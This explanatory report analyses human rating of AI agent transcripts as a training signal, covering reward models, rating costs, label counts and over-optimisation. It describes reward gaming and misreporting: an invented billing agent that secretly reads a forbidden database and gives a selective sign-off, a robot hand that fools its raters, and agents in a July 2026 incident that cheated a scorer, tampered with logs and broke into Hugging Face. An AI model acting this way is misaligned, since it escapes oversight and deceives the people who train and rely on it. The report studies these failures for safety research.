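# Human ratings of AI action transcripts as a training signal for safe behaviour: cost and gaming

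## How do human ratings of an AI's actions become a training signal?

An AI agent is a language model with tools that let it run commands, edit files, browse the web or send messages. It works step by step until it finishes the task or gives up. Developers shape its behaviour partly through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries something, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high one. In chess, the reward can be based on who wins, but there is no formula for whether an agent behaved acceptably while repairing a company's billing system.

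People can often tell whether an agent acted acceptably, so one approach is to have raters read the record of what it did and judge how acceptable it was. Training then rewards the agent according to their ratings. Critics object that long records take so much time to judge that nobody could pay for as many ratings as training needs. They also object that an agent trained on ratings may learn to look safe to the rater without being safe. Both objections are hard to assess without knowing how a rating becomes a reward, because that process determines how many ratings training needs and where mistakes can enter.

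### What the rater reads

Researchers call the record a transcript (some papers write "trace" or "trajectory"). The UK AI Security Institute's *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations* lists the usual contents as the task instruction, the agent's running commentary, its tool calls, and the tools' outputs. Transcripts get long. Institute staff ran agents based on nine models through 71 hacking exercises and collected 6,390 transcripts, many as long as a novel.

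In an invented example, an online shop asks a coding agent to repair a failing test in its billing code and forbids it to touch the live customer database. The transcript begins with that instruction. The agent lists the files and runs the test suite; 211 tests pass and one fails because an invoice total is a cent off. It remarks that a real invoice would help. It finds the live database's password in a configuration file, and at step 14 it logs in and reads forty customers' invoices, including their names and addresses. It then spots a rounding error, changes one line and reruns the tests, and all 212 pass. It finishes by reporting only that it has fixed a rounding error and that all tests now pass, both of which are true.

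The rater must judge whether the agent did the task and whether it did anything unsafe or unauthorised on the way. Here the correct answer to both questions is yes. A rater who reads only the sign-off, or who skims steps 10 to 20, will answer yes to the first and no to the second. If the agent had made its query from inside a script, and the transcript recorded only the script's name, even a rater who read every step carefully would miss the query. This last situation is called partial observability, which means that the rater sees only part of what the agent did and caused.

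A rater can answer yes or no, give a grade on a scale, or choose between two transcripts of the same task.

### From verdict to reward

Paying a person to judge every run was out of the question long before agents wrote code. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, called the direct use of human feedback as a reward "prohibitively expensive" for systems that need hundreds or thousands of hours of experience. Their way round this was a reward model, a second model that learns to predict the raters' verdicts and then does most of the scoring itself. The procedure now goes by the name of reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF. For transcripts it would run like this:

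1. The policy (the model in training, seen as a rule for choosing actions) attempts a batch of tasks, and the system stores the transcripts.
2. Raters grade a small share of them, or pick the better of two.
3. The developers fit a reward model to those verdicts, so that it gives high numbers to transcripts that raters would approve.
4. The reward model scores fresh transcripts, far more of them than people could read, and a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the policy so that high-scoring conduct becomes likelier.
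5. The policy now behaves differently, so raters judge a new sample and the loop goes back to step 3.

Skipping step 5 and collecting all the verdicts at the start can teach the policy the wrong behaviour. Christiano and colleagues tried this, using labels computed from each task's own score instead of human verdicts. The reward model captured only part of the true reward, and the policy learned to maximise that part. In the video game Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but never learned to score, which led to extremely long volleys that repeated the same sequence.

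Step 3 needs a rule that connects verdicts to numbers. For comparisons the usual rule is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It gives each transcript a score $r$ and supposes that a rater prefers transcript A to transcript B with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \frac{e^{r(A)}}{e^{r(A)} + e^{r(B)}} = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(r(A) - r(B))}}$$

Suppose the reward model currently scores run A of the billing agent, without the database login, at 1.5 and run B, with it, at 0.5. The gap is 1, so the predicted probability that a rater picks A is $1/(1 + e^{-1})$, about 0.73. The penalty is minus the natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to the rater's actual choice, which is 0.31 if the rater picks A and 1.31 if the rater picks B. Fitting the reward model means adjusting its parameters to minimise the total penalty over all comparisons. If nine raters in ten chose A, the best-fitting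 gap would be the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2.

Raters also make mistakes, even when the choice is obvious. Christiano and colleagues allowed for this by assuming a 10% chance that a rater answers at random, which lowers the 0.73 to 0.71 and caps the predicted probability at 0.95.

The formula uses only the difference between the two scores, so adding 100 to both changes nothing. Comparisons therefore rank transcripts without marking any level below which conduct is unacceptable, and if both runs contain the login, one of them is still preferred. This is a real drawback for safety training, and a yes-or-no question about unauthorised acts avoids it. But people seem to be better at comparing. The 2017 team found that people could give consistent comparisons much more easily than consistent absolute scores. On simulated robots, a reward model fitted to comparisons worked much better than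 one fitted to scores, though on Atari games neither was consistently better.

### Nine hundred labels for a backflip

Researchers had been training small systems on human judgments for years before 2017, when Christiano and colleagues, a joint team from OpenAI and DeepMind, scaled up the approach with relatively little human feedback. Contractors watched pairs of video clips, each one to two seconds long, and said which was better, that the two were equal, or that they couldn't compare them. Each answer took three to five seconds on average. With 700 labels, the method nearly matched ordinary reinforcement learning, which had access to the real reward, on eight simulated robotics tasks. Results were more mixed on seven Atari games, which got 5,500 human labels each. The agents matched or beat ordinary training on some games, but in Qbert the agent with human feedback never got past the first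 level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing.

In the best-known result, a simulated one-legged robot learned to do backflips, although the simulator had no reward for them. Training it took about 900 comparisons and less than an hour of a person's time, while the policy accumulated about 70 hours of simulated experience, according to OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017). The same team also spent two hours writing a reward formula for the backflip by hand, but it produced a less elegant flip.

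In the paper, 5,000 labels for an Atari game took roughly five hours of work, or 36 dollars at the US minimum wage, while the computing cost about 25 dollars.

This efficiency depended on short clips. Beyond a minimum length, rating time grew roughly in proportion to clip length. Longer clips gave the reward model more information per clip but less per frame, so the team chose the shortest clips that raters could take in efficiently. Raters can understand two seconds of a hopping robot without context, but not step 14 of the billing transcript, because logging in to a database is an offence only given an instruction thirteen steps earlier. In the 2017 set-up, a clip's score was the sum of the scores of its moments, and a model of that kind, which scores each step alone, could not represent the offence. Someone could cut transcripts into pieces and attach the instruction to each piece, but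 would then have to decide which other context matters.

The same project produced an early example of the second objection. OpenAI trained a robot to grasp objects, but it learned to place its hand between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. The raters saw a flat picture from one viewpoint and could not judge depth. The robot needn't have meant to deceive anyone, since poses that looked like grasping earned reward and training made them more common. The developers could fix the problem only because someone noticed it. They drew thick white lines into the scene, which gave the raters a sense of distance.

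### Where the rating and the truth part company

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three quantities that make the hand case easier to describe. The true reward is what the developers want, in practice the verdict of a careful judge who knows everything relevant and has no time limit. The human rating is the verdict of an actual rater, who has limited time and a limited view. The reward model's score is a prediction of the human rating. Training directly optimizes only the reward model's score.

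Errors enter at two steps. Human ratings can differ from the true reward because raters are tired, hurried or biased, or because the transcript leaves things out. Wen and colleagues note that people overlook subtle errors and favour answers that are assertive, flattering or long. The reward model can then differ from the human ratings because, like any statistical model, it may be trained on too few examples or applied to transcripts unlike those it was trained on. Collecting more ratings reduces the second kind of error but not the first, so a model trained on a million ratings from people who skim will learn to reproduce their mistakes.

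An example with invented numbers shows how much this can matter. Suppose the billing agent fixes the bug in 90% of runs when it uses the forbidden database and in 50% of runs when it doesn't. Raters approve any run that fixes the bug, unless they notice a login to the database. If they miss the login 60% of the time, they approve 54% of the forbidden runs (0.9 × 0.6) and 50% of the clean ones. Training on a reward model that predicts these raters perfectly will then push the agent towards the database, even though a fully informed judge would approve none of the runs that used it. If raters miss the login 50% of the time, they approve only 45% of the forbidden runs, and training pushes the agent away from the database. Raters can therefore miss some violations without making the unsafe route more rewarding, but how many they can miss depends on how much that route raises the success rate,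 which differs from task to task.

A person who reads the transcript can spot and reject behaviour that exploits a quirk of the reward model, but is fooled by behaviour that exploits a weakness in human raters' judgement. In an experiment by Wen and colleagues on question answering and short programs, human approval rose with training while correctness hardly changed.

Gaming a rating means influencing what the rater sees or believes to earn a better rating than the conduct deserves, without altering the rating process. Tampering means altering that process, for example by overwriting the stored score, changing the grading code or deleting lines from the log. A billing agent that leaves the login out of its final message is gaming the rating, but erasing step 14 from the log would be tampering. Secure storage and restricted permissions are sensible defences against tampering but have no effect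 on gaming.

Automatic scores can be gamed too. OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016) describes an agent that played CoastRunners, a boat-racing game in which players earn points by hitting targets along the route. The agent found a lagoon where it could circle and knock over the same three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats, went the wrong way and didn't finish the race, yet it scored on average 20% more than human players without tampering with the scoring.

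Over-optimisation is the effect on average scores when a policy starts to exploit errors like these. Early in training, the reward model's score and the true reward rise together, but past some point the score keeps rising while the true reward falls. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (Ye and Benton, 2026) reports this pattern in training on short stories and research plans, with a strong AI model standing in for the human expert and a weaker one as the reward model. The expert's marks improved at first and then declined within a few hundred training steps, at a point that varied considerably between runs. The damage was difficult to reverse once the policy had gone too far. Ye and Benton therefore used a version of step 5, in which they paused training at the turning point, collected fresh verdicts and updated the reward model before continuing.

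### What trains agents now

Much of the recent progress in mathematics and programming has come from training without human raters. This training uses verifiable rewards, which are computed by an automatic check, such as a set of unit tests or a comparison with a known answer. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), a survey, describes the method as RLHF with the reward model replaced by the check. The check is cheap to run and often better than a person at determining whether the agent did the task. But the billing agent's 212 passing tests would earn it a perfect score despite the database login. A developer who foresaw the login could write a check for it too, but nobody can write a check for an act they didn't foresee.

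For tasks without such a check, developers increasingly use an AI judge, a language model that rates outputs in place of a person, often guided by a rubric (a written list of criteria). *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes how the Chinese company DeepSeek used rule-based checks and test cases for tasks that are easy to verify. For other tasks, which used to require extensive human annotation, the company dropped the conventional reward model and had the model under training act as judge, guided by rubrics and what the report calls "a minimal set of diverse human annotations". DeepSeek also describes the resulting scores as highly robust, but this is its own assessment.

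There is some reason for caution about replacing human raters with AI judges that use a rubric, because a model can then exploit gaps in the rubric's wording instead of lapses in the rater's attention. *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) found that stronger AI judges reduced gaming but did not end it. When the rubric left out important faults, judges with the rubric preferred the trained model, while judges without it preferred the original. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate, concise and relevant.

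People are still involved in the process. In the system card for Claude Opus 5 (the safety and capability report released with the model in July 2026), Anthropic states that it engages workers through data platforms for "preference selection, safety evaluation, and adversarial testing", but it gives no quantities. Anthropic's *Training Data Summary* (2026) for the same model lists "preference data used during reinforcement learning", which could come from people, other models, or both. Two developers provide only limited evidence about the industry, but that evidence is consistent with automatic checks doing most of the grading where they exist, AI judges doing much of the rest, and scarce human verdicts being used to build and correct the judges.

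It is harder to say how much anyone trains on human safety ratings of whole transcripts. Even the use of AI judges for this is new. *RUBAS* (2026), which presents a method for applying rubrics to the safety of complete agent runs, calls that application "underexplored".

### What the objections would have to show

*Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026) raises two objections that are now widely accepted: in open-ended domains, human annotation is expensive and learned reward models are prone to gaming. Both are hard to dispute, but because most things worth having are expensive and most measures can be gamed, they are not enough reason on their own to discard the method.

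The cost of the method is the number of verdicts that training needs times the cost of one verdict. For a single Atari game, the verdicts cost $36 and the computing cost $25, and the 2017 team considered that economical. So spending more on verdicts than on computing is not enough to make the method too expensive.

Cost would rule the method out only if a developer couldn't pay for it even with every available saving: a reward model that does most of the scoring, careful selection of the transcripts people read, and software that helps people read them. The supply of qualified raters or the time they need may be a tighter limit than money. Ye and Benton point to cases where only a small group of people can judge well enough, or where fully evaluating each output takes prohibitively long. Training also needs new ratings as the policy changes, so slow ratings delay it even when they are affordable.

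In one sense, nearly every reward signal is gameable. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Gaming* calls a pair of reward functions hackable if some change of policy raises the expected score on one while lowering it on the other. Over the set of all stochastic policies (those that may choose actions partly by chance), a pair is unhackable only if one of the two functions is constant, meaning it gives the same value whatever the agent does. Narrower sets of policies do allow useful exceptions. But the mere existence of a policy that would please the raters and behave badly is no reason to prefer unit tests or AI judges, because the same is true of them.

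The objection has force if it is about the policies that training produces in practice. Supporting it would require evidence that training, at the strength developers actually use, produces policies that fool raters who have realistic time and tools, that fresh ratings fail to correct this, and that the alternatives do better on the same behaviour. The results could differ between a two-paragraph reply and a novel-length transcript.

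Cost and gaming are also linked, because a rater with two hours and access to the server logs is harder to fool than one with two minutes, but more expensive. In the billing example, reducing missed logins from 60% to 50% was enough to reverse the direction of training, so the cost that matters is that of the extra reading time needed to achieve that reduction.

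## What does it cost to have one transcript judged?

Nobody can judge a transcript as fast as raters compared video clips in 2017, when each comparison took a few seconds and cost less than a cent. Several research teams have published how long their raters took, and multiplying that time by a wage gives the cost of one label. The teams mostly wanted labels good enough to test AI judges against, so they probably paid for more checking than a developer would for training.

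### Four teams that counted their hours

*TRAIL* (Deshpande, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) spent the most time on each transcript. Its 148 transcripts came mostly from GAIA, a set of questions that require web research, and the rest came from SWE-bench, a set of real bugs in public software projects. Four raters with experience in software and log debugging went through the transcripts step by step. They recorded the place, type, evidence and severity of every error, then scored the whole run from 1 to 5 on four qualities, including security. This took an average of 30 minutes for a GAIA transcript and 40 for a SWE-bench one. Machine learning researchers then checked the labels in four further rounds of 20 minutes each, which brought the totals to about 110 and 120 person-minutes per transcript.

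*MAADBENCH* (Ma, Hofmann and colleagues, 2026) estimates a cost of $38 per transcript, based on a midpoint of 115 minutes and an assumed wage of $20 an hour. That pays for five people, and the first rater's reading accounts for less than a third of it. The checks changed fairly little. Reviewers revised between 5% and 6% of the steps in the 63 transcripts for which Deshpande and colleagues give results. Two hours of work also did not guarantee a correct label. *Holistic Evaluation and Failure Diagnosis of AI Agents* (2026) reports cases in TRAIL where a rater's written reason contradicts the passage the rater had marked.

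A second team spent about a quarter as much time. For *Which Agent Causes Task Failures and When?* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025), three experts read 184 logs of failed multi-agent runs and named the agent and the step responsible. They spent 30.9, 30.2 and 23.2 hours, a total of 84.3 hours, or 27.5 minutes per log. According to the paper, the experts divided the logs among themselves, discussed the ones they were unsure about, and then checked one another's work, so 27.5 minutes is the whole team's time for one log. At $20 an hour, that costs about $9. Ma and colleagues give the same price but wrongly describe the time as 27.5 minutes "per trace per annotator", which would make the labels cost three times as much.

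This average is probably too low for long runs. One system that Zhang and colleagues studied produced such long logs on GAIA that they included only a random sample of 30 questions, considering the rest too complex to annotate.

In *Counsel*, Pisupati, Broomfield and colleagues (2026) report that raters took about 20 minutes to review a customer-service transcript and 30 minutes for one in which an agent wrote data-analysis code. The three raters each had more than ten years' experience in data science. An AI judge had already flagged suspicious steps, and the raters decided only whether each flag was right. They didn't have to search for errors the judge had missed, which the team calls more cumbersome. A full review by the same raters would therefore have taken longer.

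The largest effort was *OSReward* (Sun, Cheng and colleagues, 2026), which studied agents that operate a computer through its screen. Three computer-science graduate students independently read each of 1,128 transcripts, looked at every screenshot and action, decided whether the agent had completed the task, and wrote down why. They disagreed on a quarter of the transcripts, which went to two senior reviewers. Another review covered 373 candidates for a set of hard cases. All this took roughly 800 hours, or about 43 person-minutes per transcript. Since three people read each transcript, a single reading averaged at most about 14 minutes.

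Sun and colleagues also provide rare data on the cost of finding misconduct. Their raters scored the 440 successful runs for side effects that the user hadn't asked for and found one clear violation with a lasting effect. (The scoring guide's example is an agent that deletes mail when told only to read it.) At 43 minutes each, 440 transcripts take about 315 hours, or $6,300 at $20 an hour. When violations are this rare, nearly all of the budget pays for reading clean transcripts, though a reward model learns from those verdicts too. These were everyday computer tasks that gave an agent little reason to misbehave.

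### Where the minutes go

Much of the difference between these teams comes from what they asked raters for. A pass-or-fail verdict took a graduate student 14 minutes at most, while a full list of errors took an engineer 30 to 40. A safety rating probably falls between the two. The answer can be a yes or no, but the rater has to search the whole run for anything unacceptable, even after finding that the task succeeded.

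Raters sometimes need evidence from outside the transcript. When an agent had looked something up, Zhang and colleagues' experts had to visit the same websites to find out whether the information was missing or the agent had overlooked it. *CodeTracer* (2026), a study of coding agents, gave raters the reference solution and access to the environment where the code had run, so that they could test unclear cases. TRAIL's raters didn't check outside facts at all, and Deshpande and colleagues warn that doing so would add to their two hours. In the billing example, a rater who sees only the name of a script would have to open the script, and perhaps run it, to discover the database query. A cost estimate based on reading alone therefore leaves out checks that would catch some of the worst conduct.

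Raters also need time to learn the task. Sun and colleagues' students tried out the software before they judged anyone else's use of it. Each CodeTracer rater took a set of tasks and judged every run of each one, up to 15 per task, so they had to understand each problem only once. Developers could do the same, because a policy in training often attempts one task many times. None of the teams measured how much time this saves.

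Where an error occurs also affects how much work a transcript takes to judge. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,184 failed runs by command-line coding agents. In half of the runs, the agent had made its decisive mistake by step 7, but half showed no outward sign of failure until around step 16. A rater who notices a failure therefore often has to reread earlier steps that looked fine the first time.

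Most teams also paid several people for each label. CodeTracer's team had two people label a random 15% of transcripts and one person label the rest, an average of 1.15 readings per transcript. Sun and colleagues paid for three readings of every transcript, plus the senior reviews. How much extra readers improve accuracy depends on how often raters miss things and disagree.

### What an hour costs

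The wage is less well documented than the hours. Deshpande and colleagues paid $12.66 per transcript for 30 to 40 minutes of work, or between $19 and $25 an hour. That supports Ma and colleagues' assumption of $20, at least for people with a general background in software. At $12.66, one label cost about 1,750 times as much as a comparison of two Atari clips in 2017, partly because the 2017 figure used the US minimum wage.

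In other projects, the raters were researchers whose time wasn't billed. CodeTracer used its own researchers for all of its labelling, and a developer who hired people of similar skill would probably pay more than $20 an hour. If a transcript needed a security specialist at $100 an hour (an assumed figure), the average 35-minute reading in TRAIL would cost $58 and the full procedure $192. Only some transcripts need a specialist, but those are likely to include the ones where a wrong verdict does the most harm.

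Hourly pay also leaves out set-up costs. Pisupati and colleagues' raters studied guidelines and practised on sample transcripts before they started. Huang, Arokiaraj and colleagues (2026) complain in *Annotrace* that every study of agent failures builds its own throwaway labelling tool. These costs hardly change with the number of transcripts, so they add far more to the cost of each label for a research project with 200 labels than for a company that buys 200,000.

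Zhao and colleagues called purely manual annotation of their 1,794 transcripts, which had more than 63,000 steps in total, "prohibitively expensive". They had a language model draft the labels, and two people then reviewed each complete transcript. At TRAIL's rate of 40 minutes per transcript, reading the whole collection once by hand would take about 1,200 hours and cost $24,000. That is a lot for a university group, but a company that trains large models could easily afford it.

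AI judges are much cheaper per verdict than human readers. Ma and colleagues cite an average of $1.80 per transcript for MAST, an earlier study of failures in multi-agent systems. In Annotrace, a model labels a short run in three to five seconds for a fraction of a cent per call. At those prices, a single human reading at $12.66 is worth buying only if it is considerably more reliable than the AI judge's verdict or catches different mistakes.

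### Longer tasks

All these prices come from fairly short tasks, and agents can now do much longer ones. METR, a research organisation that tests AI agents, measures a task's length by how long it takes a human expert. In its *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which METR predicts the agent will succeed half the time. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* gives about 4.9 hours (95% confidence interval 2.7 to 10.4 hours) for Claude Opus 4.5, released in November 2025. *I underestimated AI capabilities again* gives about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released two and a half months later, but warns against taking that number literally because METR has few very long tasks and has often had to guess how long they take a person. In May 2026 METR added an early version of Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, and it considers measurements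 beyond 16 hours unreliable.

*METR time horizons now 10x year* estimates that time horizons are growing tenfold per year, up from about threefold before 2024, but predicts that the slower pace will return in 2026 or 2027.

Raters will judge short tasks as well as long ones, because a model with a 12-hour horizon, which succeeds on 12-hour tasks half the time, will also attempt many ten-minute tasks in training. But developers who want to train on the longest tasks need to know whether the time to check a run grows in proportion to the time a person would take to do the work.

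There is very little evidence on this cost. Pisupati and colleagues note that an experienced engineer needs about an hour for a SWE-bench task, while raters need about two hours for an agent's transcript of one. The two hours are TRAIL's total for five people. The first rater needed only 40 minutes, about two-thirds of the engineer's time. If these ratios held for a 12-hour task, one reading would take eight hours and cost $160 at $20 an hour, and TRAIL's full procedure would take 24 person-hours and cost $480.

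Other figures in TRAIL suggest slower growth. The SWE-bench transcripts had about four times as many steps as the GAIA ones and more than twice as much text, yet the first reading took only a third longer. If this pattern continues, and transcripts grow in proportion to the time a task takes a person, one reading for a 12-hour task would take one to two hours and cost $20 to $40. However, two kinds of task are weak evidence for this pattern, and the raters may have skimmed the longer files. The SWE-bench files averaged about 617,000 tokens (words or pieces of words), far more than anyone can read in 40 minutes, although some of that was machine formatting.

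Skimming can be enough to follow the main thread of a run, but a safety rater who skims could miss a forbidden act, which may take up one line at any point. If the rater has to read everything, reading speed sets a minimum cost. Many of the AI Security Institute's hacking transcripts were as long as a novel, and a 90,000-word novel takes six hours to read at 250 words a minute. At $20 an hour, one reading would cost $120, before the rater checked anything. For safety ratings of long runs, it therefore seems better to assume that cost grows roughly in step with length than to assume the slow growth in TRAIL, unless something other than the rater can find the passages that matter.

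### Twelve hundred agents in six days

In July 2026, OpenAI agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) summarises a review of the incident by METR and Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation. Between July 7 and 13, about 1,200 agents in separate sandboxes (closed-off computing environments) used an unauthorised message board. Within four hours they had developed a universal cheat for the hacking test they were taking. They then spent days trying to get the scorer to accept it, and also tried to tamper with logs.

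The agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 agents joined the attack, according to *Investigación sobre el incidente de piratería informática de OpenAI/Hugging Face*, a summary from Argentina's defence university (UNDEF) that quotes METR's report. Two METR staff members and Greenblatt of Redwood spent six days on OpenAI's premises examining the agents' behaviour.

If all three worked eight hours on each of those days, they had 144 hours, or about seven minutes per agent and seven seconds per message or file. They can't have read everything closely in that time, so they must have read selectively. One 40-minute reading per agent would have taken 800 hours, as long as the whole OSReward project.

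Investigators can sometimes reconstruct an attack by reading selectively, because they want to know what the group did and can follow the most revealing threads. Training a reward model, however, requires a verdict on each transcript used. These verdicts take more work when agents cooperate, because an innocent-looking command in one transcript may carry out a plan that another agent posted on the board. A rater would have to read some of the other transcripts as well, and given the attempts at tampering, would have reason to check whether the logs were complete.

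### Prices side by side

The times in the upper part of the table are the teams' own measurements or are calculated from totals they published. The prices assume $20 an hour, except for TRAIL's $12.66, which is the amount actually paid. The lower part applies the assumptions above to longer transcripts that nobody has timed.

| Label | Person-minutes | Price |
|---|---|---|
| **Measured time** | | |
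| Errors that an AI judge had flagged, one rater (Pisupati and colleagues) | 20–30 | $7–10 |
| Agent and step at fault, three experts sharing the work (Zhang and colleagues) | 27.5 | $9 |
| Every error, one rater (Deshpande and colleagues) | 30–40 | $12.66 |
| Success or failure, three raters plus reviews (Sun and colleagues) | 43 | $14 |
| Every error, one rater plus four checks (Deshpande and colleagues) | 110–120 | $37–40 |
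| **Extrapolated time** | | |
| 12-hour task, one rater, slow growth | 60–120 | $20–40 |
| Novel-length transcript, one full reading | 360 | $120 |
| 12-hour task, one rater, constant share | 480 | $160 |
| 12-hour task, one rater plus four checks, constant share | 1,440 | $480 |

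## How many ratings does training need?

Suppose a developer wants a human verdict on each of 100,000 transcripts. At 30 minutes each, that takes 50,000 hours, or a year's work for 25 people. It costs $1 million if raters earn $20 an hour and $5 million if they are all specialists at $100 an hour. Comparisons cost twice as much, because the rater reads two runs for each verdict. If each transcript is as long as a novel and takes six hours, 100,000 single-transcript verdicts cost between $12 million and $60 million.

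Developers rarely publish what they spend on training or human data, so there is no reliable budget to compare these sums with. If a training run cost $100 million (an assumed figure), the 30-minute verdicts would add 1% to 5% to that cost. Even 5% would be low compared with 2017, when the labels for an Atari game cost more than the computing.

For training without a reward model, 100,000 ratings is a realistic figure. Ye and Benton trained two language models directly on an expert's scores, one per output, and saw strong gains over as many as roughly 100,000 outputs. They used this method as a benchmark for the best achievable result and considered it impractical for training.

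### What a reward model saves

With a reward model doing most of the scoring, what matters is how many labels it needs to imitate the raters well.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) gave an early answer in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Human labels were too expensive for their measurements, so they used a large reward model to label 100,000 pairs of short answers and trained smaller reward models on those labels. With fewer than about 2,000 comparisons, the smaller models predicted hardly better than chance. Above that number, more data improved all of them.

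The threshold probably no longer applies. Ye and Benton built their reward models from recent language models, whose scores already agreed somewhat with the expert's before any training on the expert's verdicts. But fine-tuning the smaller model on only a few verdicts made it worse at first, and the cheapest fine-tuning schedule they tried still started with 3,000 verdicts.

Extra labels bring quickly diminishing returns. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, prove a ceiling on how much training can improve the average answer in a simplified model:

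$$\text{gain} \le \sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

Here $M$ is the number of comparisons, $\sigma$ is the spread of quality among the original policy's answers, and $K$ limits how far training may move the policy from where it began. $p$ is the share of all possible answers that are relevant to a given task, so it measures how well labels from one task carry over to others. If labels carry over perfectly ($p = 1$) and $K$ is large, the gain is at most 4.5σ with 10,000 comparisons and 4.9σ with 100,000. With 30-minute transcripts and raters at $20 an hour, the 90,000 extra comparisons would cost $1.8 million.

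The same formula gives more reason to buy labels when they carry over poorly to other cases. At $p = 0.001$ the ceiling rises by about a third, from 2.5σ to 3.3σ. Agent transcripts may well be closer to this case, since a verdict on a billing repair is little help in judging an agent that books flights.

In the experiments, reward models trained on 600 to 300,000 comparisons followed the predicted curve closely, though for the smallest model a plain logarithm fitted about as well. The curve kept its shape when a third of the labels were reversed at random. However, all the labels came from a large reward model, and Aouad and colleagues chose the best of many ready-made answers instead of training a policy. They leave tests with human preferences and policy training to future work. Random errors also average out over many labels, unlike the consistent errors raters make when they habitually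 skim.

The ceiling applies to comparisons chosen without looking at earlier verdicts. *Efficient Exploration at Scale* (Asghari, Chute and colleagues at Google DeepMind, 2026) describes a method that uses earlier verdicts to choose new comparisons. The policy wrote sixteen answers to each prompt, and a hundred small networks attached to the reward model each predicted which of any two answers a rater would prefer. The rater saw the pair on which the predictions varied most. After every 64 comparisons, both the reward model and the policy learned from the results. With fewer than 20,000 labels, this method performed as well as ordinary label collection did with 200,000.

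Part of this tenfold saving comes from a weak baseline, since the ordinary method gathered all its labels at the start. The paper's headline figure, a thousandfold saving at a million labels, comes from extrapolating curves well beyond the data. Asghari and colleagues also used a simulated rater and single prompts with single answers, and they list agents as future work.

### Why old labels stop working

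Gao and colleagues also measured what happens as training moves a policy away from the conduct that its reward model learned from. They tracked two scores at once, the one that the small reward model gave and the one that the large "rater" would have given. For reinforcement learning, the second score followed

$$R(d) = d\,(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The variable $d$ measures how far training has moved the policy. It is the square root of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the average natural logarithm of how many times likelier training has made each output the trained policy produces. If every such output is 55 times as likely as before, the divergence is about 4 and $d$ is about 2. The coefficient $\alpha$ sets how much real improvement each unit of distance brings at first, and $\beta$ sets how quickly the reward model becomes less accurate as the outputs become less like those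 it was trained on.

With invented values of $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.5$, real quality peaks at a distance of 2.7 with a gain of 1.36. At 7.4, the policy is no better than before training. If a better reward model lowers $\beta$ to 0.4, the peak moves to 4.5 and the gain there rises to 1.79. In the experiments, larger reward models had smaller values of $\beta$, while $\alpha$ hardly changed. A penalty on distance, a common safeguard, raised the reward model's score for a given distance but not real quality, and worked much like stopping training early.

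The exact formula is now mostly of historical interest. It describes GPT-3 models that wrote single answers, and Gao and colleagues acknowledge that it fails for very small $d$. The rise and fall applies more widely. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the same curve fits methods that skip the reward model and train the policy on preferences directly. Gao and colleagues warn that the pattern could break down once models are capable enough to manipulate the score actively. The pattern also doesn't account for raters' mistakes, because their experiments treated the rater as right by definition.

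Collecting new ratings and refitting the reward model restarts the curve. If the developer does this so that training has $k$ equal stages instead of one, Gao and colleagues estimate that the final score increases by $\beta d \log k$. In the invented example, a policy that travels a total distance of 5 gains 0.98 with one stage and 4.44 with four. The estimate assumes that every new reward model is as good as the first and that the distances add up. Gao and colleagues did not test either assumption in repeated rounds.

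Ye and Benton took reward models from successive rounds of one run and used each to train the original policy from scratch. The models from the second and third rounds achieved the best possible result, but the model from the first round, which was trained only on outputs of the untrained policy, did not. The later models were also trained on more verdicts in total, so freshness may not fully explain the difference.

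For agents, labels can also go out of date when the developer changes the underlying model. Ma and colleagues gave five language models the same escape-room puzzles and checked each action automatically. DeepSeek-R1 never chose the wrong puzzle but missed the relevant clue more than half the time. GPT-5.4 nearly always found the clue but chose the wrong puzzle in a third of cases. A reward model trained on one model's actions would have had few examples of the other's main fault in its training data.

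### Fewer verdicts, with reasons attached

Ye and Benton mainly asked how few expert verdicts this cycle needs. In one experiment, Qwen3-8B, a small open model, wrote short stories, and Claude Opus 4.1 acted as the expert. In the other, Claude Haiku 4.5 planned a first experiment for an AI safety research proposal, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. The reward model was a copy of the policy's starting model. For each output, the expert wrote a critique and then gave a score out of 100.

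Training directly on the expert's marks raised those marks by 39 points for stories and 18 points for research plans. Ye and Benton then asked how much of that gain cheaper methods could recover.

Some methods changed only the reward model's prompt. They added either a rubric, which a language model wrote after reading ten graded outputs, or a few complete examples of the expert's grading. Ye and Benton generated several such prompts and kept the three that produced grades closest to the expert's. They collected 100 more verdicts at intervals to check whether real quality had begun to fall. Other methods fine-tuned the reward model on the expert's written critiques every few hundred steps.

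| Reward model | Stories | Research plans |
|---|---|---|
| No expert guidance | 8% of the gap | 39% |
| Guidance in the prompt | up to 35%, with 50 times fewer verdicts | up to 35%, with 30 times fewer |
| Fine-tuned on critiques | about 80%, with up to 20 times fewer; 100%, with 3 times fewer | 100%, with 10 times fewer |

In the right-hand column, the method that needed the fewest verdicts did no better than a reward model given no guidance. It used most of its verdicts to choose between prompts and check for decline, and updating the rubric after the first round barely helped. Fine-tuning needed thousands of verdicts but kept working over several rounds.

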